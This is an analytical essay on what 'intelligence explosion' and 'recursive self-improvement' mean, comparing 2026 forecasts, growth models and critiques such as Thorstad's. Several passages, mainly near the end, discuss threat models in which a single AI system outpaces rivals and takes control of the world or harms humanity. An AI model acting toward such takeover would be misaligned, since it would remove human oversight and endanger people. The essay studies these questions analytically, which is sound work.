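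Participants heard a definition of "intelligence explosion" when the term first came up. The paper's main text defines it as AI developing more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grow exponentially. Past a certain point, the process sustains itself without people. The interview protocol instead defines it as "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension".

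The two versions differ considerably. AI capabilities were already growing exponentially by some measures in 2025. One participant planned around METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, assuming it doubled every four months. Starting from the one- to two-hour tasks of the time, he thought 40 hours might be five doublings away. Five doublings at that pace take 20 months and involve no acceleration. In the first version, "exponential growth" fits both this existing trend and an explosion, so only the clause about a process that no longer needs people distinguishes them. The second version requires something nobody had yet observed and adds a condition about human understanding.

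The first version also isn't quite consistent. If each generation of AI doubles capability and takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Growth stays exponential only if the gains shrink as the intervals do, and then it is hard to see in what sense each generation is "better than the last time".

Participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, though they disagreed widely about when an explosion would happen and how fast it would be. Only two disliked the term "intelligence explosion". The rest were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research.

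This makes it easy to count the same people on both sides. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, so one could report that 23 left the possibility open. But 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 14 participants doubted explosive growth without clearly dismissing recursive improvement. They would count as open to the idea in a headline about recursive improvement and as doubters in one about explosive growth.

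Field and colleagues report that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. A PhD student, for example, doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, and a company researcher complained of an "all or nothing view" of something that looked much more gradual.

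Participants explained the split in different ways. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail one after another, and that their leaders encouraged them to talk about the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who raises the idea risks looking like a crackpot. Others pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. The interviews covered few people and did not use random sampling, so they are better evidence about the reasons than about how common each view is.

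The clearest evidence of a split also concerns an earlier step, how AI will come to automate research. An explosion depends on what happens to the pace of progress after that. Two people who agree about how research will be automated can still disagree about the pace that follows, because they may have different views about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Forecasts from November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The update's 2027 forecast is for a narrower event, the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and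 their colleagues all think this will probably happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A few months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

A superhuman AI researcher is close to what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability, which leads to self-sustaining acceleration only if the returns to research effort are high enough. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50% once AI has fully automated the research. Someone who took "probably" to mean 70%, accepted that 50%, and treated the two milestones as the same would give a 35% chance that the researcher arrives in 2027 and acceleration follows. Chan and colleagues project that the acceleration would become recognisable only about ten months after full automation. Lifland and colleagues may well put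 the chance of acceleration above 50%. But the subtitle presents the researcher and the explosion as one event, so a reader who doesn't share that view of the returns can't use its date as a forecast of the explosion.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040. He gave both forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026.

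| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, as reported in 2022 | World output doubles over four years before it doubles over one | None | About two in three |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2023 | Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | Two years after AI can do every task | 20% (median) |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2025 | Progress accelerates through software alone, once AI has fully automated the research | None | About 50% |
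| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | End of 2027 | More likely than not |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | End of 2028 | About 20% |

The forecasts "probably in 2027" and "20% before 2029" are far apart partly because they are about different events. Erdil's 20% is for an event that requires an intelligence explosion and its result, while the 2027 forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, which might exist for years without either.

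The AI Futures Project's 35–65% is the better comparison, as it also concerns AI that beats the experts. Erdil allows an extra year, which should raise his figure, but he also requires an explosion to be the cause, which should lower it. If he thought AI could beat the experts by 2029 only through an explosion, that requirement would not lower his figure. His figure would then be lower than theirs despite the extra year, so they would disagree about what will happen, not just about definitions. That disagreement is much smaller than the headlines suggest, particularly for whoever at the AI Futures Project is nearest to 35%.

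### An illustration: 90%, 45% and 9%

A single forecaster can give very different numbers without being inconsistent. The following probabilities are invented for illustration and don't come from any source:

- There is a 90% chance that AI will make technological progress accelerate.
- If it does, there is a 50% chance that the acceleration will be fast, with years of progress in months.
- If it is both real and fast, there is a 20% chance that it will be local, with one project outgrowing the rest of the world.

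The chance of a fast acceleration is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The chance of a fast and local one is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. A forecaster who uses "intelligence explosion" for any self-reinforcing acceleration should say 90%, provided this acceleration would be self-reinforcing. One who reserves the term for a fast, local explosion should say 9%. An audience that hears "90%" and imagines a single AI taking over the world within weeks will think the forecaster considers that outcome ten times as likely as they do.

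The definition also determines which news should change the forecast. If new measurements made acceleration certain, the first number would rise from 90% to 100%, but the last would rise only from 9% to 10%. If news that leading companies had stopped sharing ideas instead doubled the chance of a local explosion to 40%, the last number would double to 18% and the first would stay at 90%. Someone who worries mainly about a single runaway project should therefore watch how quickly ideas spread between companies more closely than most graphs of AI progress.

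The same evidence can raise a forecast under one definition and lower it under another. Visible acceleration, as at Anthropic in 2026, makes an intelligence explosion in the broad sense more likely, but makes one that begins without earlier acceleration less likely.

The multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened. Local explosions, for example, are much more plausible when progress is fast. Suppose the chance of a local explosion is 20% if the acceleration is fast but only 2% if it is slow, and 11% averaged over both cases. Multiplying 45% by 11% instead of 20% gives about 5%, roughly half the right answer. For the same reason, it is risky to multiply median answers from separate survey questions, where different people answered each one and nobody stated the combined probability.

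### What a forecast question must specify

A question about an intelligence explosion needs to settle at least the following:

- The quantity that grows. World output, the pace of technology and the abilities of AI can move apart for years, as Yudkowsky's self-driving cars show.
- The size of the change, and the baseline. If AI progress at one company already runs at 1.9 times its old pace, "ten times faster than now" means 19 times faster than before.
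- How long the new pace must last. Without a minimum, one exceptional month could settle the question.
- The cause. A question might require AI to account for most of the speed-up, or require the speed-up to continue with staff and computing power held fixed.
- The role left to people. The AI Futures Project's researcher could exist at a company that still employs hundreds of human ones.
- The number of projects. If the explosion has to be local, the question should say how far ahead the leader must be, and of whom.
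- The run-up. A definition with a standing start needs a limit on earlier growth, such as no four-year doubling of world output.
- When the clock starts. Alexander describes Yudkowsky's expected transition as lasting between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one begins to measure.
- The conditions and the deadline. In a pilot survey of eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, METR (2025) asked for forecasts of acceleration and its effects under several hypothetical conditions. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown should say what happens to it if there is one.
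- Who decides, and from what evidence. Companies hold most of the relevant data, and a question that only their staff can answer is of little use to anyone else.

A question that meets these requirements could be whether, by the end of 2028, at least one AI company will have progressed for six months at five times its average pace for 2024. A year's progress at the 2024 pace would then take about ten weeks. The index and the auditors would be named in advance, and a yes would require the auditors to attribute more than half of the speed-up to AI. People with opposite views of AI could bet on this and agree afterwards on who won.

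They would not have settled everything they care about. The company might make five times the usual progress and still be nowhere near superintelligence, or its rivals might keep up throughout. A forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw the same difficulty with "red lines", the thresholds that are supposed to trigger a response from governments or developers: the more concrete the line, the less it has to do with the abstract explosion people are worried about. Several linked questions capture more of what matters than a single one, because a forecaster who has to give separate probabilities for acceleration, speed and a runaway leader can't let a 90% for one obscure a 9% for another, or the reverse.

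## Which definition each objection refutes

A sound objection to one kind of intelligence explosion may not apply to the others, and the same is true of forecasts. For example, Hanson's doubts about a single project outgrowing the world don't rule out explosive growth spread across thousands of firms, and he expects something close to that.

### Thorstad's target

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a philosopher's case against an explosion and is unusually clear about what he rejects. The claim has three parts:

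- The quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and it grows because they improve themselves.
- Growth accelerates, and it stays fast while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude.
- It continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person and controls humanity's future.

He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach human level. He disputes the growth, and he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the whole claim is false.

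Thorstad accepts that exponential growth accelerates in a weak sense, but points out that it is often too slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. He says most advocates have hyperbolic growth in mind. He also stresses that the growth has to last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbola for world population that reached infinity in 2026, but by late 2026 the population had not followed that curve.

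This target combines an outcome like Chalmers's with a growth curve like the one Cunningham and colleagues require. It is stricter than either alone, so an argument could refute it without refuting either part.

### Five reasons to doubt the growth

Thorstad first argues that growth on this scale would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen starts with a low probability and needs very strong evidence. That seems right for the definition he is targeting, but looser definitions require less evidence. For example, it doesn't take extraordinary evidence to believe that AI might double the pace of research at one company for a year.

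Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. For computer chips, he relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, which found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He argues that replacing people with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself, whoever works on it.

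Some economists reject the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American policy group EIG, covers work by Fort and colleagues that finds they are not. But even if Bloom and colleagues are right that they are, their chip figures support Thorstad less than they appear to. Chip density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. The industry had to keep hiring people to supply that effort, but AI researchers run on chips. If each doubling of density had added more than 14% to the industry's research capacity, progress would have sped up even as ideas got harder to find. Eth and Davidson argue more generally that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

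Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If a program's designers can speed up nine-tenths of its work but not the rest, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. Such a limit would rule out an intelligence explosion under any definition that requires unlimited growth, but not under the one from Chan and colleagues, since a tenfold speedup is enough to fit years of progress into months. The limit also rises as AI learns to speed up more of the work.

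GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, October 2026) models such a moving limit. Better capabilities let AI take over more research tasks, and greater efficiency lets it do more work per chip on the tasks it already has. Both have to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimates that capabilities probably are improving fast enough, while efficiency is close to the threshold and could fall on either side. In 49% of his simulations, AI progress kept accelerating with computing power and human labour fixed. Those are about even odds, but for a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad disputes, since AI progress could sustain its own acceleration for two years and still stop far short of a thousand times human intelligence.

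Computing power for experiments may be a harder bottleneck to ease. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that research labour and computing power may be "gross complements", meaning roughly that a shortage of one limits how useful the other can be. If the pace of progress is the harmonic mean of the two, a thousand times as much labour with the same chips doesn't quite double the pace. If the pace depends instead on the square root of their product, the same increase makes progress about 32 times as fast. A result like the first would rule out most versions of a software explosion, including a brief one, but it would be much less of a problem for an explosion that also includes chip production.

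The fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, packing in more risks overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually run into such limits. This refutes only a definition that requires literally infinite growth, since growth could still be very large before it stops. Davidson and colleagues' estimate leaves room for software alone to multiply effective compute about 10 trillion-fold.

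### Cleverer researchers or more of them

The fifth reason matters most. Thorstad argues that intelligence rises far more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

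If research ability works the same way, the chip calculation supports him. Each doubling of density would add a fixed amount of ability, raising it from 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4. The first doubling adds 100% and the second 50%, but the eighth adds only 12.5%, which is no longer enough to offset the extra 14% of effort.

How fast growth appears depends partly on the scale, since the Elo ratings used for chess are logarithmic. Thorstad invites advocates of an intelligence explosion to produce a plausible metric that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now such a metric, though it covers only tasks with checkable answers.

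Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them becomes more intelligent. The extra researchers may duplicate each other's work or run out of computing power for experiments, but their number can grow in proportion to the number of chips rather than logarithmically. Thorstad's fifth reason is therefore a good objection to an explosion in how intelligent AI systems are, but a poor one to what Ord calls a labour explosion.

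| Definition | If Thorstad is right that growth can't keep accelerating |
|---|---|
| Broad usage | Survives, because it sets no level that AI has to reach |
| Narrow usage | Defeated if growth slows before AI is far beyond people |
| Chalmers | Survives unless growth falls well short of exponential |
| Davidson and colleagues | Survives as a burst of very fast progress |
| Chan and colleagues | Survives as a burst that fits years of progress into months |
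| Cunningham and colleagues' "self-sustaining acceleration" | Survives as a temporary stage |
| Cunningham and colleagues' "intelligence explosion" | Defeated |

Thorstad does not rule out the bursts. He says that falling research productivity may not severely threaten work that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He doubts only that research can improve AI by many orders of magnitude.

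### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, on which more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. He supports it by saying that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important.

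Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's Turing example. First, it comes from the very start of computing, when easy improvements were still plentiful, and one early observation can't show that a trend will last for many generations of machines. Second, it shifts from intelligence to design ability, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can avoid the second problem by speaking only of design ability throughout, but then it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that Turing's advantage over an average person was small.

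This is convincing as criticism of the evidence, but it weakens the conclusion less, because Chalmers's argument doesn't require acceleration. Thorstad himself calculates that intelligence would grow a thousandfold in twenty years if it doubled every two years, and Chalmers allows decades. To refute Chalmers, a critic would have to show that growth falls well below a steady exponential.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some are plausible but modest, such as giving AI more to read. He observes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Others, such as the possibility that only one insight is missing, merely amount to hoping that an explosion will happen. The last is a reading of history that Thorstad thinks is wrong.

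Bostrom derives hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one more unit. He bases this on Moore's law, assuming that capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort rose 18-fold, and that intelligence didn't double every time hardware capacity did.

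The first correction changes little. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit, but the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed for one more doubling, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the last. If each doubling takes 14% more effort than the last, the effort per unit falls by 43%, compared with 50% under Bostrom's assumption of constant effort per doubling. The correction lowers the exponent in Ord's equation from 2 to about 1.8, and the curve still reaches infinity in finite time. So Thorstad's case against Bostrom, like his case as a whole, rests mainly on the claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

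### Ideas in AI research itself

Thorstad's evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes mostly from chips, drugs and crops. In November 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at AI research directly, in a post called "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?" According to the summary in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

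An intelligence explosion is less likely if ideas get harder to find, but this rules out only the simplest argument for one, in which every doubling takes the same amount of research. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much harder ideas get. The estimates that Chan and colleagues use already allow for ideas getting harder, and their central values still point to acceleration.

The rising price is also compatible with more than one outcome. If each unit of progress costs 30% more than the last, but the company's spending rises by 50% in the time it takes to make one, progress speeds up while returns diminish. This is the pattern Garicano and Imas found, and it can continue as long as someone supplies the money. Their finding therefore bears mainly on self-sustaining acceleration, where AI itself has to make up for the rising price. Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had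 reached a compatible conclusion, that the loops were still too weak but appeared to be getting stronger. That is an objection to the claim that an explosion has begun, but someone who expects one in 2028 can accept it.

Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes AI's success in mathematics to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from different fields, which let it find easy results that people have missed. He expects the same in AI research, where each automated researcher might do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one.

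If AI research has many overlooked ideas, they could become easier to find for a while even if ideas get harder to find in the long run. That would support a temporary burst more than an endless explosion. A mathematical proof is also much easier to check than most research decisions, and METR found that models were weak at research that is hard to grade.

### Refutations by definition

Some writers have argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney (2010) defined self-improvement as an increase in Kolmogorov complexity in an isolated system. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the shortest way to specify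 them is to list them.

On this definition, self-improvement is nearly impossible. An isolated system receives no outside input, so the original program determines all its successors. The millionth can be described briefly as "run the original program and stop at successor number 1,000,000". Writing that number takes about 20 bits, so the millionth successor's complexity can exceed the original's by little more than 20 bits plus the length of a short fixed instruction.

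The mathematics is sound, but complexity is the wrong thing to measure. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero began with little more than the rules of chess and played against itself until it was far stronger than any person. Anyone with the original code, the same starting numbers and enough computing power could regenerate the final version, so its complexity hardly rose even though its play improved greatly. Real AI systems also don't improve in isolation, since they read new text, run experiments and learn from the results.

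The logician Selmer Bringsjord (2012) required a machine to become a hypercomputer, a hypothetical device that solves problems no ordinary computer could solve in any amount of time. One such problem is determining, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. An ordinary computer can't turn itself into a hypercomputer by rewriting its software, but none of the definitions from Good to Chan and colleagues requires it to. An AI that outdid every scientist alive could be an ordinary computer. The objection would be stronger if human minds were themselves hypercomputers, as Bringsjord has argued elsewhere, but it would then be an argument against human-level AI and have little to do with an explosion.

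Yudkowsky replied to both that the "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality". If a machine rewrites itself until it can do in a day what takes humanity a century, it makes no difference whether its complexity has risen. He considers the size of the returns on reinvestment to be the open question.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. At Anthropic in 2026, a model wrote most of the code, but people still chose what to build, and training produced a new model instead of altering the old one. One could fairly conclude that no single "self" was improving itself. That would count against the strict term "recursive self-improvement", as Favaro and Clark use it, but it wouldn't slow AI development. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic's redactions to METR's report came shortly before a share sale aimed at a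 valuation of $1.4 trillion. This is a better reason for doubt, because it concerns whether the acceleration is as large as METR estimated.

Yudkowsky's reply limits arguments for an explosion just as much. Good's definition makes an ultraintelligent machine a better designer than any person, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one, or that its successors would come quickly. One could also define an "explosive" AI as one that always designs a successor twice as good in half the time. The quality of its successors would then grow without limit by a definite date, but the definition gives no reason to expect that such an AI will exist.

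The growth equations have the same limit. It is a theorem that an exponent above 1 leads to infinity, and only measurement can show whether the exponent for AI research is above 1. Yudkowsky's own argument passes this test, because he relies on evidence about human evolution for his claim that returns are high. Tyler's fares worse, because it depends so heavily on his wide definition. (A definition in a law or a company's safety policy does have physical effects, but only through the people who act on it.)

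### From helpful AI to runaway AI

Equivocation is the fallacy of using one word in two senses so that an argument appears to hold together. With recursive self-improvement, it can go like this:

1. AI is already helping to improve AI, so recursive self-improvement has begun.
2. Recursive self-improvement leads to a runaway increase in intelligence.
3. A runaway increase is therefore imminent.

The first step is true if the term covers any AI that contributes to its own development. The second is plausible only if the term means a loop strong enough to keep accelerating without help. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam makes nearly the same point, noting that people use the term for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself unaided.

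Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, comes close to making the full argument. He infers from Anthropic's statement that its pace of progress might have doubled that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. He then says the consequences will transform every life on the planet. But Anthropic uses a doubled pace as its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Its published definition of recursive self-improvement, from Favaro and Clark, requires full autonomy, which nobody has reported.

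The Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* bases predictions of an explosion on "a simple observation", that machines have steadily surpassed people in one domain after another, from chess in 1997 to Go in 2016 and poker in 2017. None of those machines designed its successor. Sandberg's linear takeover, which involves no feedback, would produce much the same list of human defeats.

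Jack Clark is a less clear case. In *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), he introduces a lecture to the International Monetary Fund by calling it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". His evidence is that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, and he asks the audience to expect significant, rapid change. If "singularity" means accelerating change, his conclusion doesn't go beyond his evidence, but a banker who knows the word from science fiction could easily take it as a claim about runaway machines.

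In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes strong recursion from weak recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into its own production, as iron tools are for iron. Ball thinks it would be wrong to hand control of AI development to AI, and he supports laws against doing so. But he worries about the effect on policy if people miss the distinction and treat any use of AI in AI research as a step towards catastrophe, although researchers have used AI this way for years. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't make weak recursion safe to ignore, because a company could move from weak to strong recursion one automated task at a time.

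### From no runaway to no drastic change

There has been no sudden runaway, and the opposite mistake is to infer from this that nothing drastic is happening or will happen. This inference relies on two meanings of "explosion", first a leap to godlike intelligence and then any upheaval at all.

Noah Smith's use of "intelligence explosion" shows how easily the meaning shifts. His July 2026 essay, *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, says that not much had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion", which treats the explosion as already under way. By November he was discussing whether one would ever happen. The July essay also quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who says that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be incremental: "No takeoff. No explosion." Sosin still expects AI to reshape the economy, but a reader who remembers only the slogan might wrongly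 conclude that it won't.

Some of the best-known sceptics are careful not to deny that AI could bring large changes. Naam expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says AI is probably as big a change as the Industrial Revolution. He expects faster growth, but less than many in Silicon Valley predict, because some steps won't speed up. Even if AI invented many cancer drugs, each would still have to go through years of clinical trials. Imas and his colleagues argue that if AI agents cooperate well enough, firms could grow far beyond their present size, which could make the economy drastically different from today's.

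Steady exponential growth is enough for drastic change. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, the longest time horizon would go from 27 hours to about 14 years of full-time work in three years, even if the doubling time got no shorter. The trend may not last that long, but showing that growth isn't hyperbolic doesn't rule out such a change.

A well-known argument from Bostrom and Yudkowsky holds that AI could become superintelligent so quickly that a single system takes control of the world. Thorstad doesn't claim that ruling out an intelligence explosion rules out catastrophe, but he says that anyone who still expects one then has more to prove. They have to explain how an AI would get that far ahead when rivals and governments had time to react, how it could destroy humanity with more ordinary abilities such as hacking, and why people should act now instead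 of leaving the problem to a better-informed generation. Those are fair demands, but the third assumes that slower growth puts very powerful AI far in the future, and growth that doesn't accelerate can still produce it within a few years.

### Does the dispute matter?

In November, Smith argued that people concerned about AI safety spend too much time on the question. His argument has two main parts.

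The first is that if an explosion is possible, it will happen, and people can do little about it. Halving the speed of AI progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe governments could bring one about. He also doesn't think alignment research could keep up once the explosion had started.

The second is that steady progress would produce much the same result. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. At the current rate, it will soon be superhuman in most domains. In his preface to Naam's essay, Smith predicts that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. Even the economic effects of steady progress might be hard to distinguish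 from those of an explosion, because technologies such as electricity tend to spread quickly through an industry once they become worth adopting.

Smith is right that anyone who prepares only for an explosion could be caught off guard by AI that reaches the same level steadily. But the two paths can leave very different amounts of time to respond. Suppose AI takes ten years to go from human level to vastly superhuman on the steady path, and one year in an explosion. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could pass five on the first path and none on the second. If governments slowed the explosion to half its speed, it would last two years, and the legislature could pass one law. Smith calls a gain of a few years "small potatoes", but it could be most of the time available to a government with no plan.

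Speed also affects who ends up in charge, since a short lead gives a bigger advantage when progress is fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people can't always leave the resulting problems to more advanced AI, because some decisions have to be made before that AI exists.

Smith wants to set aside the question of whether progress will be steady or sudden, but by his own argument the value of slowing AI down depends on the answer. He allows that a slowdown might give alignment research time to catch up if progress is steady, but says it would fail if progress is sudden.

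Until someone knows whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or later, a plan has to work in both cases. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi rejects plans that need more time than a 2027 superintelligence would allow, and plans that assume 2027 and have no fallback if it takes longer. He has not yet seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.
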